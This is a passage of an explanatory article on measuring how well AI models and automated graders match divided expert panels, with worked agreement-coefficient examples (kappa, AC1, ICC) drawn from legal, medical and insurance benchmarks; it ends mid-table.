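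Whether to ask a model for probabilities or sample its answers repeatedly depends on what the user wants to know. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that, across 120 experimental settings, stated probabilities better predicted how much annotators would disagree, while repeated sampling better predicted the majority's label. An insurer that wants to know which claims will divide its handlers should ask the model for percentages. If it wants to know which answers customers will get, it should sample repeatedly, because a model can give 60%, 30% and 10% and still recommend full payment every time.

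### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Courts with several judges routinely publish how their panels split. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the court whose cases the two lawyers had annotated for RAVE. The dataset has 17,604 pairs, each made up of a case and a convention article. The judges disagreed on only about 7% of the pairs, and roughly 60% of the divided votes in seven-judge chambers had a single dissenter.

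The team trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict from the facts whether the court would find a violation. They then measured the distance between its probabilities and the judges' votes on 1,575 later pairs. If six of seven judges found a violation, for example, the ideal probability was 86%. They also tried two changes. One was to train the model on the vote shares instead of the verdicts. The other was temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities after training. The distances below are multiplied by 100:

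| Version of the model | 1,463 unanimous pairs | 112 split pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| Trained on vote shares | 24.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| Trained on verdicts, then flattened | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

The model was much further from the judges when they disagreed with each other. Training on vote shares hardly helped, probably because the judges were unanimous on 93% of pairs, and for those pairs the vote shares and the verdict are the same.

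Flattening seems to help a great deal on split votes, but Xu and colleagues do not count this as a real improvement. It pushed the probabilities towards 50:50 everywhere, so the distance on unanimous pairs rose by almost half. A 50:50 forecast is only 36 points from a six-to-one vote, while the ordinary model averages 41 points on split pairs. A benchmark made up only of contested cases would therefore reward a model that always predicts 50:50. Flattening is usually meant to make a model's confidence match how often it is right, and it did so here, cutting the average gap between the two from 23.8 to 3.0 points. A model's confidence can thus match its accuracy even when its probabilities are a poor match for the judges' votes.

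The split cases were harder for LegalBERT, but among them, difficulty had almost nothing to do with how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07). This is weak evidence about current models, since the researchers left out large language models because there was no agreed way to measure their calibration. The judges also discuss a case before voting, so their votes are less independent than the ten handlers' answers.

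### Policy wording and ordinary readers

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), an insurance study, used token probabilities and showed how easily they change. It gave 15 models 138 short claims written in the style of real policies, each defining a type of cover and describing a loss. In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policyholder was covered, with about 30 answers per claim.

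These respondents were lay people recruited online. That suits the study's question, because American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a text, and some have consulted chatbots about it. The results therefore measure how closely models match the public rather than claims handlers.

The team asked about every claim in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some added "not", and some asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, only nine produced the same judgement in all nine versions. When the researchers followed "do you agree" with "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered", the share of claims that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points, even after they allowed for the reversed meaning.

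Some of this instability comes from mishandling negation rather than from inconsistent judgements about insurance. One version asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which people also find confusing. GPT-4 was steadier than most, giving the same judgement in at least eight versions for 68 of the 138 claims. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 claims in the plain yes-or-no version.

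The researchers compared the models with people using *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight line fitted to the model's probabilities explains. With the best wording for each model, GPT-4 reached 0.60, the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27.

A line can fit well when the probabilities are far too extreme, so even 0.60 does not mean that GPT-4's probabilities were close to the public's split. On the fitted line, as GPT-4's probability that a claim was covered rises from 0% to 100%, the share of people who said "covered" rises by only 52 percentage points. If the probabilities had matched the public's split, that share would have risen by 100 points.

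One large mismatch involved a sculptor whose policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She had filled her bathtub with paint, and when the tub cracked, the paint seeped through the floor and damaged her walls. GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 85 points higher than for "not covered", but only 17% of people thought she was covered. The question given to the model may have contributed to the mismatch, because it asked only how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub arguably is one, but people may have said no because paint is not water.

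Most of the models are small or old by current standards. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues that tested GPT-5. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly robust to changes of wording but still did not correlate well with people's judgements. A benchmark maker who uses token probabilities should test several wordings and report the range. Insurers can use a measure of how much readers disagree about what a policy means, because ambiguity can itself affect who wins a dispute.

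### Repeated runs compared with a medical panel

Some researchers treat repeated runs of one model as if they were a panel. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, used language models to repeat a Delphi study in which 24 experts had rated 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology on a seven-point scale. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again until they reach consensus or stop. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each question five times, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

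In the study, a question had consensus when the middle half of its ratings lay within one point of each other. The experts reached consensus on 78.3% of the questions, and the models reached it on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and temperature.

Llama 3's results are the clearest warning against reading this as better judgement. At the lowest temperature it reached consensus with itself on all 180 questions, yet its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of them. Five runs of a model share the same training, so they share any mistakes that training left. Running the model again is like asking one handler to read the floor claim five times. The answers show how consistent the handler is, but all five may be wrong if the handler has misunderstood the exclusion. Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that the models' agreement reflects internal consistency and is not evidence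 of validity. Nobody could check most of the answers anyway, because the questions were about what would happen by 2030.

The researchers also found that fewer differences between the models and the experts were statistically significant at higher temperatures. They concluded that raising the temperature brought the models closer to the experts, but more random ratings make any difference harder to detect. The share of questions on which GPT-4o's median rating equalled the experts' barely changed, from 46.1% at the lowest temperature to 46.7% at the middle one.

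Newer models are just as consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible choices, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They asked 25 physicians about each dilemma once and 12 models ten times each. The typical dilemma split the physicians about 18 to 7. On 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians more, with an average correlation of −0.005 between model inconsistency and physician disagreement.

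This does not show that the models are overconfident. The physicians' spread reflects disagreement between people, while each model's spread reflects how much a single adviser's answers vary between runs, and few patients would want a doctor whose recommendation changed each time they asked. It would be fairer to compare each model with a single physician who answered each dilemma ten times. Chandak and colleagues point out the danger that if one model advises millions of patients, its priorities will replace the variety of priorities those patients would have met among doctors.

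Answers with little spread can also be accurate. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the text. Lay people recovered about half of the terms, experienced lawyers 59%, and language models 88%. Differently trained models tended to give the same answer. But when the parties had agreed to something unusual for the market, the models were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers could check whether the models' shared answers were correct because they had the original contracts, but a panel's split doesn't provide such a check.

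### How many experts a split needs

All these comparisons treat the panel's split as the profession's true split, but a small panel gives only a rough estimate of it. If six of ten panelists would pay in full, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all handlers runs from about 31% to 83%. With a panel of 100 and the same split, it would run from about 50% to 69%.

The most common answer can also differ between panels. Suppose that 60% of all handlers would pay the floor claim in full, 30% would pay part of it and 10% would pay nothing. If an insurer drew many random panels of ten, part payment would win outright in about 11% of them and tie with full payment in another 8%. A model that gave the true shares would still be about 0.15 away from a panel's split on average, half of model B's distance. Benchmark makers should publish this unavoidable distance next to the models' scores.

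Small samples affect *AcuityBench*, which has 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed about how urgently a patient needed care. Five physicians judged each case, and the researchers sampled each of 12 models five times. No model came close to the physicians' split, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. Part of the gap may come from the design, because physicians could choose a boundary between two levels of urgency, whereas the models had to name one. The set also includes only cases on which the original five physicians disagreed, and another five would probably disagree somewhat less.

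One expert's labels are not enough to estimate a split. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* points out that having one label per item does not mean the whole profession would give that label. The paper also treats an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might decide differently.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses. In one case, six dermatologists were divided between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, among other conditions. The researchers generated 1,000 splits compatible with the rankings, rather than settling on one, and counted how often each diagnosis came first. Haemangioma led in some splits and melanoma in others. An AI system that listed three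 diagnoses without melanoma included the leading one in 70% of the splits, while a system that listed both haemangioma and melanoma included it in all of them.

Across the whole dataset, the leading diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A system's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable splits, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar systems. These figures depend on a setting the researchers had to choose, which represents how much they trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues therefore recommend testing several values.

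Ignoring the split can also make a system look safer than it is. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied AI systems that list several possible skin conditions and are meant to include the right one a set share of the time. They calibrated the lists to a 72% target using voted labels, but the lists fell short of it by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own diagnoses.

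### Matching a split that contains noise

Like partial credit, distribution scoring can reward a model for matching experts' mistakes. If the handler who would refuse the floor claim would do so because they misread a date, part of model A's good score comes from predicting that mistake.

This matters less if the probabilities are only a forecast. An insurer would like to know that one handler in ten will refuse a claim of this kind, especially if refusing is a mistake. But it would not want a model to match the panel by refusing one such claim in ten at random, because customers with identical claims would then get different decisions. Matching the split is therefore a sensible aim for stated probabilities but a poor one for decisions.

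The benchmark maker can also remove some of the noise before scoring. The result depends on how much there is:

| Panel split after the handlers reread the file | Model A's log loss | Model B's log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6–3–1 (nobody changes their mind) | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 7–3–0 (the refusal was a misreading) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 10–0–0 (all the disagreement was noise) | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Correcting one misread date leaves model A ahead, but if all four dissenters change their minds, model B was right to be confident. This is another reason to have experts judge some cases twice.

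Some evidence suggests that a panel's split reflects more than who happened to be on the panel. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* used 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists and compared those labels with the labels of three other radiologists. When the first five were unanimous or nearly so, the other three matched the majority 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the 60% expected from the split. This does not prove that the minority had good reasons for their labels, since radiologists who wavered at random would produce similar figures.

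Other splits may be impossible to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 58% success in picking out disputed HealthBench cases with the 78% that an earlier study achieved on photographs of diabetic eye disease. A model that fails to match a split may therefore lack information that the case does not contain. With a large enough panel, a benchmark maker can check this by measuring how well half of the experts' answers predict the other half.

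## Agreement coefficients and where they mislead

Testing whether half of a panel predicts the other half requires a measure of how closely people agree. Statisticians have proposed dozens of these measures, called agreement coefficients, and the same ratings can show poor agreement on one and good agreement on another. The coefficients differ mainly in how much agreement they attribute to chance.

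### Raw agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement, also called raw agreement, is the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when they never agree on the answer that matters most. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two radiologists who each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal, with no overlap between their fives. They agree that the other 190 are normal, so their percentage agreement is 95%.

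Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is raw agreement. *P*ₑ is chance agreement, the rate at which the two raters would agree if each gave every answer as often as before but assigned the answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. Each radiologist calls 2.5% of the films abnormal, so chance agreement is 0.025² + 0.975², or just over 95%, and kappa is −0.03.

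Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement rate to the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0.36 therefore means that two people disagreed 64% as often as they would have by chance.

### Two kappas from published figures

In the HealthBench gradings that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 77% of the labels were "met" and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so raw agreement was about 77.5%:

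*P*ₑ = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This calculation uses one overall share of "met" grades for all the physicians, because different pairs graded different cases. The resulting coefficient is strictly Scott's pi, an older relative of kappa. A few cases had more than two graders, and counting pairs of physicians instead of cases gives 22.0% disagreement and a kappa of 0.38.

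Two of the claims experts who checked *InsClaimBench* reached a kappa of 0.82. Their judgements of individual rules were as follows:

| | Expert B: true | Expert B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: true | 3,086 | 126 | 3,212 |
| Expert A: false | 332 | 1,872 | 2,204 |
| Total | 3,418 | 1,998 | 5,416 |

They agreed on 3,086 + 1,872 rules, or 91.5%. Expert A answered "true" 59.3% of the time and expert B 63.1%, which gives the chance agreement:

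*P*ₑ = 0.593 × 0.631 + 0.407 × 0.369 = 0.524

kappa = (0.915 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.82

Most of the gap between the kappas of 0.36 and 0.82 is real, because the physicians disagreed more than two and a half times as often. But part of it comes from the mix of answers. If the physicians' chance agreement had also been 0.524, their 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.53 instead of 0.36.

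The insurance table shows where the experts disagree, which neither coefficient does. Expert B called 332 rules true that expert A called false, while A called only 126 rules true that B called false. For HealthBench, the published rates imply that when one physician marked a criterion as met, a second agreed about 85% of the time (positive agreement), but when one marked it as not met, a second agreed only about half the time (negative agreement). Negative agreement matters most for anyone using the benchmark to find bad responses.

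### When one answer is common

Kappa can vary widely while raw agreement stays the same. In every row of this table, two raters agree on 90% of cases, and both say "yes" the same proportion of the time. The last column gives AC1, an alternative to kappa explained below.

| Share of "yes" | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
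| 90% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.91 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Researchers call this fall the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it becomes noticeable once the common answer makes up more than about 60% of the total.

The fall in kappa is less strange than its name suggests, because in the bottom row the two raters never say "no" to the same case. Each says "no" to 5% of cases, so 90% is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, and a kappa near zero is reasonable. Kappa is higher in the row above because when one rater says "no", the other agrees half the time. In practice, kappa is hard to compare across benchmarks, because one with many obvious "yes" cases gives a lower kappa than a balanced one with the same raw agreement.

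*Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* also describes a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they use each category. Suppose two handlers agree on 60% of claims. If one approves 60% of claims and the other 70%, kappa is 0.13. If the second handler approves only 30%, chance agreement falls and kappa rises to 0.26, although the handlers' approval rates are now 30 points apart instead of 10.

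### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the first paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some cases. A guess works like a coin flip, so it produces agreement half the time. Coin flips also produce an even mix of answers, so a lopsided mix suggests that there was little guessing. If *p* is the average share of "yes", Gwet estimates the share of cases that involve a guess as 4*p*(1 − *p*). Half of that is chance agreement:

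*P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

AC1 uses this value as the chance agreement in the kappa formula. For the HealthBench gradings, this lowers chance agreement from 0.65 to 0.35 and raises the coefficient from 0.36 to 0.65.

In Gwet's main example, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people but get a Scott's pi of −0.03, which he considers counterintuitive. But all 118 of their agreements are on "plus". For each of the other seven people, only one rater chose "minus". If "minus" is the diagnosis that matters, the low pi is more useful than the high percentage agreement.

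Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. AC1 therefore compares actual agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. AC1 can also be high because raters give one answer most of the time. If two handlers each approve 90% of claims at random without opening the files, they will agree on about 82% of claims, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. The radiologists who never agreed on an abnormal film have an AC1 of 0.95.

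The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers and had set the lengths so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. When two people both guess, they agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the researchers doubled the number of wrong agreements to estimate chance agreement. They subtracted this estimate from raw agreement to get what they called true reliability, then compared that with several coefficients across 384 sets of ratings.

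| Measure | Average | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | |
| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 31% |

When one answer was correct 99% of the time, true reliability was 0.56, but kappa fell to 0.04. This is good evidence that kappa can badly understate the reliability of people who are trying to answer correctly. But a rater who noticed the pattern and gave the common answer every time would also do well under the researchers' definition of reliability. The questions about the bars also had correct answers, which many judgement tasks lack.

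AC1 estimates how much agreement remains after removing random guesses, while kappa measures whether the raters can tell one kind of case from another. A benchmark usually needs kappa, because an expert or grader who approves everything is no use. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used AI to analyse complaints about AI on social media, one of two annotators sometimes chose the common answer for every item in a subset. Kappa for those subsets was 0, and the researchers relied on AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. A careful annotator can get a 0 this way, because the subset contains no evidence that they would recognise the rarer answer. The remedy is to add more cases where that answer is likely.

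Switching coefficients after seeing the results is hard to defend. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend choosing the main coefficient beforehand and reporting it with raw agreement, label frequencies and at least one alternative coefficient. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows why this helps. Its annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.41 while AC1 was 0.85. Together these figures imply that raw agreement was about 88%, but that when one annotator said "yes", another did so only about half the time.

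### Ordered answers

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between full and part payment as being just as bad as one between full payment and refusal. Weighted kappa takes the distance between answers into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between the raters / average distance expected by chance)

With linear weights, the distance is the number of steps between two answers. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so large disagreements count for much more. Suppose two handlers decide ten claims:

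| | Second handler: full | Part | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handler: full | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Part | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two raters agree on seven of the ten claims and are one step apart on the other three, so the average distance is 0.3 with either linear or quadratic weights. The distance expected by chance is 0.76 with linear weights and 1.06 with quadratic ones. Ordinary kappa is 0.51, linear weighted kappa is 0.61 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.72, so a study has to report which weights it used. Ten claims are also too few for weighted kappa. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that it needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale.

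Weighting kappa does not fix the problem that arises when one answer is very common. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded AI extracts from court judgments. One grade went to most of the items, and the weighted kappas collapsed. The paper reported AC2 instead, which is the weighted form of AC1 and is open to the same objections.

### Larger panels and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to panels of three or more. For each case, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, which is 40% for the ten handlers on the kitchen floor claim. *P*ₒ is the average of this share over all cases. *P*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share of the ratings, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. The raters can differ from case to case. Every case must have the same number of ratings, though, as James (2026) notes in *Counting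 on Consensus*, a guide to choosing a coefficient.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings, and unordered, ordered or numerical answers. It would suit HealthBench, where cases had between two and five graders. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and unordered answers, but alpha is closer to Scott's pi, because it calculates expected disagreement from the raters' pooled answers instead of from each rater's answers separately.

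### Amounts, averages and strictness

For payouts and scores on a long scale, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Handlers A, B and C earlier set payouts for a floor, a roof and some jewellery. From these nine payouts, the standard formulas estimate the three variances as 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The last two differ from the noise variances calculated earlier because they are estimates for handlers and claims in general, not just these nine payouts. One handler's payout therefore has an ICC of 3.5 / 5.5, or 0.64. Averaging all three handlers' payouts cuts the rater and remaining variances to a third, which raises the ICC to 0.84.

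In *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs* (2026), three evaluators scored AI-written leaflets about childhood illnesses. The intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.24 for one evaluator and 0.48 for the average of three. Both figures are legitimate. The higher one applies if a benchmark's answer key is the panel's average, but it doesn't measure how reliable a single expert is. The researchers had earlier reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, which they withdrew.

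Borgohain and Mariathas also use "ICC" for the share of HealthBench's variance that comes from differences between physicians, which is 2.4%. A low ICC in this sense is good, because it means that the label depends little on how strict the physician is.

Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for any of these coefficients. Suppose one handler offers £2,000, £4,000 and £6,000 for three claims and another offers £5,000, £7,000 and £9,000. Their correlation is 1, although the second handler always offers £3,000 more. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.47, but the ICC for consistency, which ignores differences in strictness, is 1. A study should therefore name the version it used.

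| Ratings | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered answers | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more ratings of every case, unordered answers | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing ratings or unequal numbers per case | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Amounts or scores on a long scale | ICC for absolute agreement |
| One answer very common | Kappa with positive and negative agreement, and AC1 as a check |

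### "Fair", "substantial" and "questionable"

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary.

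Other researchers label the same kappa values differently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which a kappa of 0.28 for major depression counted as "questionable". Landis and Koch would have called it "fair".

The choice of coefficient can also change the label given to the agreement. In a study of personality disorders, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) obtained a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial") from the same ratings. Switching from kappa to AC1 would move the agreement among HealthBench's physicians from "fair" to "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to using this scale of labels for AC1 at all, since AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa when raters have similar habits.

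The labels also don't show how serious a disagreement is. The insurance experts' coefficient of 0.82 is labelled "almost perfect", but a claim in that benchmark has about 23 rules, so the two experts disagreed on roughly two rules per claim.

### Several ratings of the same case

A confidence interval shows how far a coefficient might move with a different sample of cases. The usual formulas assume that the ratings are independent, which is rarely true in benchmarks. The two insurance experts made 5,416 pairs of judgements, but these covered only about 19 families of claims, each with an original claim and its variants. An expert who misreads the original may repeat the mistake on every variant.

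If *m* is the number of judgements in a family and *r* is the correlation between disagreements within it, the variance of the agreement rate grows by a factor of about:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval around the experts' 91.5% would be about ±0.7 percentage points. But each family has about 285 judgements, so even a correlation of 0.05 between judgements in the same family would multiply the variance by 15 and widen the interval to about ±2.9 points.

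Resampling whole groups of related ratings avoids having to guess how strongly the ratings within a group are correlated. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had clinicians judge 50 AI responses to 33 prompts. To calculate intervals for kappa, Afrasyab repeatedly drew 33 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa each time using all the responses to the drawn prompts. For the two independent clinicians, raw agreement was 74% and kappa was 0.47, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.68.

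AC1 for the same pair was 0.50, 0.03 higher than kappa. Afrasyab takes the difference as a sign that kappa is modest partly because one answer was common. This is weak evidence, because the gap is small and AC1 is usually higher than kappa. The modest kappa mainly reflects the clinicians' disagreement on a quarter of the responses.

That interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that published variance formulas ignored the choice of raters. The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of prompts. Afrasyab, also a physician, rated the same responses and reached a kappa of 0.88 with one clinician and 0.59 with the other.

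Ignoring groups can also create false findings. Borgohain and Mariathas had 29,511 cases but only 34 criteria. Once they accounted for cases being grouped by criterion, neither criterion length nor response length was a statistically significant predictor of disagreement.

### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of answers. We could calculate raw agreement, chance agreement, kappa and the difference in the experts' habits from the four counts for the insurance experts, and a reader who prefers AC1 can calculate it from the same counts. For a larger panel, the equivalent is a list of how many members chose each answer for each case.

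Readers also need raw agreement and one chance-corrected coefficient that suits the data, with an interval that keeps related ratings together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because nearly all the answers to some of its questions were "no".

A single figure can still hide two different groups of cases. Suppose ten handlers are unanimous on 60 claims and split six to three to one on another 40. Average agreement between pairs is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40%, or 76%, but agreement on each claim is either 100% or 40%. Reporting results separately for unanimous, mostly agreed and divided cases would show the difference.

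## Comparing a model's agreement with that between experts

Developers often report that a model agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. They make the same claim for automated graders, language models that score other models' answers in place of experts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, reports that three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with a language model on 95.7%, and concludes that the model works "within the range of human expert judgment". A model can often match the level of agreement between experts just by giving the most common answer.

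### Forty per cent against sixty

Two handlers picked at random from the ten agree about the kitchen floor claim 40% of the time (18 of 45 pairs). A model that always answers "pay in full" agrees with a randomly chosen handler 60% of the time, because six of the ten gave that answer. The model scores 20 points higher without reading the file because it never gives a minority answer, as four of the handlers did.

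The same thing happens whenever experts disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a share *p* of a large profession, at least half, prefers the first. Two experts agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second:

expert-expert agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

agreement of a model that always gives the modal answer = *p*

The model's lead is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is never negative:

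| Share choosing the modal answer | Two experts agree | Model agrees with an expert | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With more than two answers, expert-expert agreement is the sum of the squared shares. This is an average of the shares weighted by the shares themselves, so it can't exceed the largest share. For a large profession split like the ten handlers, agreement would be 46%. Within the panel itself, it is only 40% because experts are not paired with themselves.

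If all three experts gave every item a yes-or-no label, their 92.6% agreement means that they split two to one on about 11% of items. A model that always sided with the majority would then have agreed with the average expert 96.3% of the time, which is the highest score possible. The tested model's 95.7% is close to that maximum, and one would expect any model that has learned the majority view to beat 92.6%. A score below 92.6% would be more informative, because it would mean that the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

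The test is weaker still when experts hardly agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the kappa between human raters was only 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert at least that well, but none agreed with any human well enough to count as reliable. The two strongest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so a researcher who checked one model against another would have greatly overestimated the labels' reliability. The paper proposes measuring agreement between people first, and scoring models only once that agreement is high enough.

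### Comparing with an average or a vote

Some studies accidentally favor the model by scoring it against the panel's average while scoring the experts against one another. On the floor claim, a model that answers "pay in full" matches the panel's vote 100% of the time, individual handlers match it 60% of the time, and pairs of handlers match each other 40% of the time. Comparing the 100% with the 40% would make the model look exceptionally good.

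*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific figures, reports that its AI system came within one point of the raters' average score 93.4% of the time, while two raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities and that the result does not show superhuman performance.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an automated image grader with four people who labelled 168 images, first using their majority label and then each person's labels separately. The grader's kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. Its kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between pairs of people was 0.53. The second comparison is the fair one, and it shows that the grader behaves much like a fifth annotator.

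### HealthBench's grader and its physicians

OpenAI checked HealthBench's automated grader against the physicians' gradings described earlier. Raw agreement would have been almost useless for this check. Physicians gave the label "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that marked everything "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time, almost as often as physicians agreed with each other (77.5%).

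OpenAI used macro F1 instead. The F1 score combines precision and recall, as in NOHARM's scoring. For one label, it can be written as:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases both marked "met" / (grader's "met" marks + physician's "met" marks)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. If 77 of 100 gradings are "met", a grader that marks everything "met" has an F1 of 2 × 77 / (100 + 77) = 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of only 0.44.

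GPT-4.1, which OpenAI chose as grader, reached a macro F1 of 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. The physicians' published disagreement rate implies a macro F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians, so GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician slightly more than another physician would. The derivation above predicts a small lead like this for any grader that tends towards the majority view.

The overall figure also combines themes on which physicians disagreed at quite different rates, so a grader should be compared with physicians on the same theme. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives HealthBench's macro F1 as 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. These overlapping ranges can't show on which themes the grader does worse than a physician would.

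OpenAI's comparison shows that the grader recognises unmet criteria about as well as a second physician, which is useful to anyone who would otherwise hire one physician per response. The comparison can't show who is right when the grader and a physician differ. Since nearly all cases had only two physicians, it also can't show whether the grader agreed with most physicians.

### PRBench's grader and its experts

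*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check for finance and law. It has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, written by 182 professionals. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe fault to +10 for an essential point. An independent expert reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

To choose a grader, the team took responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Two experts and three candidate graders marked whether each response met each criterion. The figures for the graders are averages over the two experts:

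| Grader | Macro F1 with experts | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
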